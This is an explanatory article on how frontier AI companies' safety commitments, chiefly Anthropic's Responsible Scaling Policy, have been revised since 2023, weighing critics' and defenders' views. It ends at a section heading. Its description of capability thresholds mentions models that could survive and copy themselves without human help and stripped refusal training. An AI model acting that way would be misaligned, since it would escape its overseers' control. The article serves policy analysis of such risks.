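# Have AI companies' responsibility commitments changed over time, and how do they compare with earlier technology industries?

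## What AI companies have promised, and what counts as a change

Frontier AI companies are those that train artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made many public promises about the dangers of their products, which range from helping an amateur build a biological weapon to acting outside human control. They have also rewritten many of those promises, in some cases several times a year.

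Nearly all of what AI companies have promised is self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry writes for itself and applies to itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Older industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and social media, also wrote rules for themselves, and their longer records can be compared with the AI companies' short one.

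A commitment is a public statement in which a company binds itself to a practice. It can be firm ("we will pause training") or very loose ("we may consider a delay"), and much of the argument over whether the promises have weakened is about how firm they are now compared with before.

### Four kinds of promise

The best-known kind of commitment is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out how a company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do if so. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The core promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low.

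Companies have also made pledges to governments. In July 2023, seven of them made eight promises to the Biden administration, including one to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the White House fact sheet that lists all eight, titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

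Some of a company's duties are part of its legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (noted on its chief executive's website, above Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Changing a company's legal form takes votes and filings, so it is slower than editing a policy on a website. Anthropic linked its first safety framework to its legal structure by requiring the board to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

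Companies have also set rules on products and permitted uses. Anthropic promised in 2023 to maintain and enforce a policy that bars customers from, for example, using its models to produce content that could cause direct and severe harm to individuals. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Rules like these affect revenue most directly, because each one means turning away some paying customers.

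### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a series of if-then statements with four parts. The capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, and a test shows whether a model has reached it. The required safeguard is what the company must have in place at that level, and the consequence is what happens if the safeguard is missing.

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) is a good example because it is unusually explicit. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable for those abilities to matter much. A later model that might help someone make a biological weapon could fall under the next level, ASL-3.

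Anthropic first defined the threshold for ASL-3. A model met it if access to the model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model could also meet it by completing half of a set of tasks on surviving and copying itself without human help. A model capable of explaining how to make a weapon that could cause such a catastrophe counted as ASL-3 even if it had been trained to refuse, because a thief could remove that training for under 1% of the original training cost.

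Anthropic promised to test for this every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a training run would have needed without any improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose a model at 1 unit falls just short of triggering the warning. If the margin is right, the danger begins at about 6 units, and the next test comes at 4, so Anthropic finds out in time. If tests came only at every tenfold increase, training could pass 6 units before the next test. However, the sixfold margin was an aim and was hard to verify. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish it.

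ASL-3 required one set of safeguards for further training and another for release. To continue training, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts spent at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

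Anthropic made a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. If tests suggested that a model was close to a dangerous level and the security was not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and study the result. If the warning was false, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to that level, training would stay stopped until the security was in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and its executives would consider deleting them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, calls the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could imagine substantially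 loosening the restrictions, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe.

Everything in the chain depends on the threshold, which was vague. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks by the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that a "substantial increase" in risk has no fixed measure. Safeguards cost money, so a company that cared only about the letter of its policy would have a reason to decide that the increase was not yet substantial. The federation still thought the frameworks were worth having, as costly signals that the developers were serious.

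Other companies link capability thresholds to safeguards differently. OpenAI currently has two threshold levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A published framework does not necessarily include a promise to halt release or development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. It was published by METR, an evaluation organisation that had helped Anthropic write its first policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

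### A timeline

- **December 2015.** OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit, with the stated purpose of advancing AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free of any need to make a financial return.
- **April 2018.** OpenAI published its Charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.
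- **June 2018.** Google published its AI principles.
- **July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- **September 2023.** Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
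- **May 2024.** Sixteen companies signed pledges at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- **From mid-2024 to December 2025.** A wave of frameworks followed, from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's count had reached twelve by the end of 2025.
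- **2025.** The early publishers revised theirs. Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2 in the spring, and by December OpenAI was on version 2 and Google DeepMind on version 3.0.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and lists three further revisions by the end of May.
- **September 2026.** President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as reported by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

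### Text, conduct and enforcement

People who say "the commitments changed" may mean that the text, the companies' conduct, or the power to enforce the promises changed. Each can change without the others, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes a lot of confusion.

Changes to a commitment's text are the easiest to check, since anyone can compare two versions. The edits that matter are material changes, which alter what a commitment requires, who must meet it, when it applies, how strongly it binds, or what disclosure or consequence it carries. Even a small edit can be material. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in what it described as a minor revision, but the edit widened the class of insiders that its ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. Anthropic announced that edit. A material change is silent if the company's own account of the revision does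 not identify it, whatever the reason for the omission.

Conduct is what a company does, and it can get worse or better while the written policy stays the same. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic's new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. A company can also do more than its policy requires. In its April 2026 revision, Anthropic made explicit that it remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require a pause. That November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, and that no incident had forced the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The accounts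 of the late tests and the training delay both come from Anthropic itself. This is a common problem with evidence on conduct, because outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to report.

Enforcement depends on whether someone outside the company, such as a regulator, court, insurer or auditor with real powers, can detect a broken promise and penalize it. No such body could enforce the 2023 White House pledges, and government regulators would not do so, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). The accord of September 2026 also created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply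 with it. A promise that a company made voluntarily in 2024 can therefore carry legal weight later, even if its wording stays the same.

A company can weaken its written commitments while its conduct improves. Suppose a company called Alder publishes a framework that says "We will stop training if a model sets off our danger test and our security is not ready." That year it runs the test once, in a hurry, using two employees and no outsiders. The next year Alder changes "will stop" to "may stop", but it also starts testing every month, hires outside experts to attack its safeguards, and holds a model back for six weeks to fix the problems they find. A critic and a defender of Alder could each write an accurate article about that second year, yet the articles could seem to contradict each other.

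The weaker wording still matters, though its effect may not show for a while. Suppose that in the third year a rival releases a stronger model, Alder's own model triggers the test, the security is not ready, and Alder trains anyway. This would have broken the promise as originally worded, and an employee or a journalist could have said so, but it does not break the new version. Nobody outside could have punished the company in either case, so changing the verb removed only the risk of embarrassment. People disagree about how much that risk restrains a company under competitive pressure.

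In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relayed an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning a unilateral promise to slow or stop in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including strict filters on biological questions and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Both can be right, because Calvin was criticizing a change in the written policy while Amodei was describing how the company had acted.

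Some people think the record as a whole shows that competition and money have weakened commitments the companies once presented as firm. Defenders of the revisions say the early promises required measurements nobody could make and sacrifices that achieve little when only one company makes them. In their view, the companies have replaced those promises with ones they can keep. Others think enforcement matters more than wording or good intentions, and that a promise nobody outside the company can enforce will last only as long as it suits the company.

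## The view that the promises have eroded

Many critics think that AI companies made strong safety promises when keeping them required little sacrifice, and weakened them as the sacrifice grew. The best-known statement of this view is the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and regularly asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published by the institute that companies had once promised to release new systems only with matching safety measures, but were now "planning to release them even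 if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, described the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's panel is expert but not neutral. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries.

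SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, is more cautious. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that some commitments appeared to have weakened "without clear justification". Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher argued more bluntly in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to put shipping a model ahead of a commitment when the two conflict. She also cited Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who has said that the companies should not be allowed to evaluate themselves.

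### How a promise becomes expensive

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, as Gallagher recounts, that even an AI company whose founders care mainly about safety has to behave like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier. They reasoned that such a company needs investors and suppliers of computing power to fund training runs that cost billions of dollars, and that these backers will not tolerate safety commitments that get in the way of returns. They predicted that safety frameworks on their own "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient."

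Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher thinks the pressure grows with the commercial stakes whoever is in charge, even if they are neither negligent nor cynical.

A promise to pause costs a company little while the trigger is unlikely to be met soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month pause would cost a company $2 billion, and that the reputation for caution it gains from the promise is worth $100 million a year in recruits and goodwill. If there is a 1% chance that a model will trigger the pause this year, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million, well below its benefit. At 5% the company breaks even. At 50% the expected cost is $1 billion, ten times the benefit.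 If the company's sales grow until the same pause would cost $10 billion, the break-even point falls to 1%. The promise can therefore become a net loss well before any model reaches the threshold, even if the company's leaders care about safety as much as they did at the start. This is why critics expect companies to rewrite such promises before they would have to pause, rather than break them when the threshold is reached.

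Commercial pressure can affect how a company tests its models before it affects the company's written commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, said that the old framework had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure, but critics treat his remark as some of their best evidence because he defends the rewrite.

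In the last step, one company's weaker text becomes the starting point for the others. Some frameworks now contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses that apply if a rival has already released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, because one more poorly protected model adds little risk when an equivalent is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow standards to weaken collectively over time, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called it an incentive for "a collective race to the bottom".

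### Why the order of events matters

Almost any single edit has a defensible explanation. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic loosened a footnote on insiders, which could have been a sensible clarification. Critics object mainly to the timing, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, that same month and so loosened the standard just as it began to apply.

Critics see the same pattern over longer periods. The blogger Zvi, who relayed Calvin's exchange with Amodei, collected several such complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Ruben Bloom said Anthropic employees assured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic later did so, employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason not to worry, and then Anthropic dropped that policy's central promise too. Eliezer Yudkowsky,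 a long-standing critic of the AI companies, asked only that people "not always be surprised in the same direction".

Yudkowsky's remark rests on the idea that someone who is honestly correcting mistakes should find some rules too strict and others too lax. If companies nearly always loosen burdensome rules when they revise them, they are probably responding to something other than the evidence. But the first frameworks may all have been too cautious, in which case honest learning would also loosen them. The timing of the revisions is inconclusive too, because a company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it. Any judgment of the revisions therefore depends a lot on what the companies say they learned.

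When Anthropic introduced version 3, it said it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A company that learns some ability is less dangerous than it had feared has a good reason to require weaker safeguards. If it learns instead that the safeguards are expensive and that rivals will not copy them, that explains why it wants to drop the promise, but the model is just as dangerous as before. Anthropic told Business Insider, according to Firstpost, that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi reads Anthropic's own review as showing that the policy had also failed to produce agreement about how much risk the models carried, especially in biology. None of this is evidence that the risk had fallen.

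Stelling and colleagues make a more technical version of this complaint. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening. If a company stated the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, anyone could check whether a new threshold still kept the risk below that limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion, so there is usually no stated limit to check a revision against.

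Karnofsky's remark about pressure gives the defenders a partial answer. If a strict rule tempts a company to find its models harmless, relaxing the rule might make its risk assessments more honest, even though the risk itself is unchanged. Gallagher instead concludes from the same facts that someone other than the company should write the standards and check the results.

### What the promises had bought

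Critics also care about the order of events because people acted on the promises in the meantime. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said that adopting such a policy should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice when further scaling was too dangerous and react appropriately. Researchers relied partly on that signal when deciding whether to work at Anthropic, as did others when deciding whether to support it.

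Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi also reproduces an older exchange in which someone complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood, not promising that they would never change. Habryka acknowledges that the policy had always said Anthropic could revise it.

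Habryka nevertheless thinks that Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable". He argues that the company gained trust by publishing it and should face some consequences for going back on it. This position is narrower than Russell's and easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether a pause would have made anyone safer.

### The objection about new duties

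Defenders of the revisions say that critics count every loosened clause and overlook what the companies have added. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers credited Anthropic with commitments to outside review, and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. He described version 3 as an attempt to find the firm commitments with the most leverage in the environment the company faces. He thought the new commitments "still have some heft", particularly those to much more verifiable transparency about risks, with third parties involved. Even SaferAI's head, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that it was "a big step" for many companies to write their plans down at all, though he said many were still far from adequate.

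Habryka, a critic, argues that a company cannot try out different firm commitments to see which ones work, because a commitment it is willing to swap was never firm. This seems too strong as a general rule, since businesses often renegotiate contracts. But they do so with the other party's consent, and nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to version 3.

The other reply is that some duties cost companies far more than others. Publishing a risk report takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, while a duty to stop training could cost billions. A framework that gains ten duties of the first kind and loses one of the second can therefore end up longer and more detailed but much cheaper to obey. The institute's reviewers seem to have weighed the changes this way, as they praised Anthropic's outside reviews but still asked it to reverse its retreat on pausing. The objection does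 show that "the frameworks have got weaker" is too crude a summary, and that the erosion argument is about the clauses that could stop a product.

### What the view predicts

If this account is right, the weakening should appear mainly in the clauses that burden companies most, such as those on pausing, conditions for release and expensive security. The lighter duties to test and report should remain or increase in number. A revision that loosened reporting rules but kept the pause commitments would be hard to reconcile with this account.

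If this view is right, companies should also say little about the commitments they remove and publicize the ones they add. The missing change logs fit this pattern, but Anthropic's biggest revision, version 3, fits it poorly because the company announced it itself. Zvi, who thinks version 3 broke important promises, thanked Anthropic for the advance notice.

On this view, safety staff would be expected to lose influence as models approach the thresholds, because that is when following their advice starts to hurt the business. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. These criticisms concern who has the final say, and they don't show that safety staff have been losing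 disputes.

The last prediction is that companies will restore strong promises only after an outside shock, such as an accident, a scandal or a new law, because ordinary competition does not reward a company for going first. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said it should be possible to slow or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has spoken in favour of a pause. But according to the institute, all these statements depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, and no company has offered to move first.

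If a company kept a promise even though doing so badly hurt its business, that would count against the view. The nearest example so far is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract as a result. Zvi gives Anthropic credit for this, and says he has more hope for stands a company takes now than for ones it promises to take later. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but it concerned how a customer could use a model and did not slow the company relative to its rivals.

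Anthropic's six-week training delay is more relevant because it did involve speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He was more impressed by Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. He estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These figures measure the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic, which could be high even if a delay achieves little.

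Zvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Habryka had earlier set up a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, after Hubinger said there was a substantial chance that they would. By the spring of 2026, the market's probability was about zero.

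## The view that the revisions correct unworkable promises

Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he never saw a long voluntary pause as a main purpose of safety frameworks. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea for three other reasons. A public target would push a company to build safeguards quickly, because missing it would be embarrassing. Governments would find it easier to require practices that companies had already tried. And linking tests to specific dangers would help people agree on how dangerous the models were. None of these reasons depends on a promise that can never change. He says he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had known that people would treat the first version as permanent.

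Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time. He says he mainly wanted to fix design flaws, and that the rewrite was not a response to high risk from current models or to any recent news about regulation. Anthropic gives more weight to competition and politics in its account. Karnofsky acknowledges the difference and thinks both accounts are honest.

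### Why one company's promise may fail

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. The total danger from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models.

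Suppose two companies, Birch and Cedar, must each decide whether to hold back a risky model or proceed with it. The invented scores below show how much each company values each outcome, counting both safety and profit.

| | Cedar holds back | Cedar proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch holds back** | 3 each | Birch 0, Cedar 4 |
| **Birch proceeds** | Birch 4, Cedar 0 | 1 each |

If Cedar holds back, Birch gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by proceeding. If Cedar proceeds, Birch gets 0 by holding back and 1 by proceeding. Birch is better off proceeding in both cases. The same is true of Cedar, so both proceed and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

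Now suppose Birch promises to hold back whatever Cedar does, and everyone believes it. Cedar gets 3 if it also holds back and 4 if it proceeds, so it proceeds, and Birch gets 0. The promise has made Birch worse off without restraining Cedar. A conditional promise works better. If Birch will hold back only when it can verify that Cedar is doing the same, Cedar gets 3 for joint restraint and 1 for a race, so it holds back.

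Anthropic's current policy includes some conditional promises of this kind, but Karnofsky doesn't expect much from them, because a company can rarely be sure what safeguards its rivals have or how capable their unreleased models are. He also thinks the real situation differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If Cedar scored joint restraint at 1 and a race at 2, it would reject even Birch's conditional offer. Better coordination would not be enough in that case, because the companies would disagree about whether to slow down at all.

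The argument depends heavily on giving a value of 0 to one company holding back alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in today's politics a pause would instead make Anthropic look deluded, while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a proposal that everyone stop is more credible from a company in the lead. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in future, but doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to commit to one.

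One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that "cautious" describes how a developer behaves, so a careful company that matches the speed of careless ones is no longer careful. This seems right about speed. Anthropic could still have better safeguards than an equally fast rival, but it would have to show that it does. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected this problem, before keeping the promise had made it lose the lead.

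### Thresholds that were hard to read and expensive to cross

The old policy required Anthropic to recognise when a model had become dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come early enough for a company to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is dangerous. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and more than nine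 months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Tests of how well a model can do AI research raised similar doubts. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that confidently ruling out that ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

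Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at the next thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching within two years. RAND, a research organisation that has defined security levels for AI models, says the highest level is "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause that might last years, or security so strict that it would slow the company about as much.

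Ambiguous tests and huge penalties together made the pressure that Karnofsky described harder to resist. A clear test result is hard for a company to explain away, but here the evidence was unclear enough that a company could easily answer "no".

Removing the penalty doesn't improve the tests, and Anthropic's new risk reports rely on the same ambiguous evidence. But a company can report that the evidence is mixed, whereas a threshold requires it to decide yes or no.

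The old targets also distorted planning. The ASL-3 goal of making models hard to trick into helping with weapons was demanding but achievable, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have got as far without the policy. Meeting it required new filters, changes to the systems that serve customers, rules for exemptions, and cooperation from teams with other priorities. The results on security were more mixed. He worries that the focus on protecting model weights led the company to neglect many duller improvements that would have made it safer in general. At ASL-4, staff could either try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. Karnofsky compares setting targets to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

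### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. They became more favourable after considering Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause to proceed, which would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice.

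This comparison is persuasive only if Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Someone who gave the old promise a 20% chance of working would see the exchange as a real loss of safety. Even Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

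The main additions are a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and risk reports, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. A system card describes a model's test results and safeguards, while a risk report must also estimate the overall risk and explain why the company decided to go ahead. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which Williams and Freund particularly welcome because a model can be dangerous before its release. If Anthropic justifies a decision partly by comparing its risks with those of its rivals, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

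The roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly. One goal is to build automated attacks on its own safeguards that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. By April 2026, Anthropic said it had met two goals by launching experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These are modest achievements, and keeping the ambitious goals when they prove difficult will be a harder test.

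Risk reports, however, cannot block a release. Zvi points out that Karnofsky counts this as an advantage, and that the reports follow their own schedule instead of coming out with each new model. Lacking that power may make the reports more candid, but they offer little to someone who valued the old policy because it could stop a release.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that Anthropic let its pledge look binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's core promise as "a public commitment", but a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that this exception was broader than the one in the first version, which covered only an extreme emergency.

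Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it. This defends his own record better than Anthropic's. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka says that Karnofsky was consistent with him over the years, but that other employees never told Habryka the policy depended on what rivals did.

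Another objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund say it is "grading its own homework", and that version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky answers that suitable reviewers are scarce. A reviewer would see highly sensitive material, and Anthropic could hardly dispute an unfair verdict without revealing that material. Many of the non-profits that could do the work might also hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. The company is running trial reviews, and since April its trust has been able to request one. But as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models, without needing outside reviewers.

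Rivals may also copy the looser promises and skip the reports. Karnofsky hopes good reports from Anthropic will embarrass other companies into matching them. He also thinks a company with little interest in safety would have dropped a pause commitment as soon as it mattered, so the world loses little if it drops the commitment now. The second point is stronger, because embarrassment works only if customers, employees or politicians care enough to compare the reports, and Karnofsky admits that the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

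The objection that follows most directly from Anthropic's own reasoning is that the law could change companies' incentives. In the two-company example, a fine of 2 on any company that proceeds would make holding back the better choice for each, whatever the other did. Williams and Freund therefore argue that a company that blames collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to companies, but he replies that politicians more readily require what companies already do, so working examples of risk reports and outside review may lead to law sooner than grand promises would. That may be true of reporting duties, but it is less convincing for a duty to pause, because if each company waits for the others, none will have a working example to offer.

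Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, used his running thread, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, to object to Anthropic's last-minute loosening of its rule on insiders in May 2025. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that late changes can be reasonable. He thought voluntary policies give less assurance than people suppose, and are valuable more for showing how companies are thinking than for the commitments themselves. Greenblatt answered that outsiders need time to understand a change and push back before it takes effect. He would not trust such policies to keep the public safe without much more outside visibility and auditing. Cotton-Barratt was sympathetic, and suggested a public comment period before each revision. Karnofsky did gather private feedback on drafts of version 3.0, though this falls well short of public comment.

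### What should happen if the defenders are right

A company could make all these arguments sincerely or to cover commercial motives, and its later behaviour is better evidence of its motives than its explanation. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* suggested that the change could be read as a startup's ethics becoming greyer as its valuation rises, and noted that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion.

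If the revisions are honest corrections, companies should explain what they removed. Anthropic did this for the pause commitment, but Williams and Freund found that it also dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason.

Companies should also keep the safeguards they already have. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 lowered none of these safeguards, and in version 3.4 Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Keeping them is only a mild test so far, because Anthropic has said it could run those protections at reasonable cost.

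Anthropic's reports should include unwelcome findings more often, since admitting that a model has a dangerous capability no longer commits the company to stopping. If Anthropic keeps concluding that its models fall just short of each threshold, the old commitment to stop was probably not what kept it from reporting such findings.

Finally, companies should hold back when they find a concrete danger, even though no rule forces them to. The delays and pauses of 2026 are possible examples. Karnofsky says he would not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. Under version 3.0, a company that proceeded would have to explain how its safeguards compared with its rivals' and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The defence would look much weaker if Anthropic reported a high risk, released the model anyway, and said little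 on either point.

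## The view that voluntary promises need an outside enforcer

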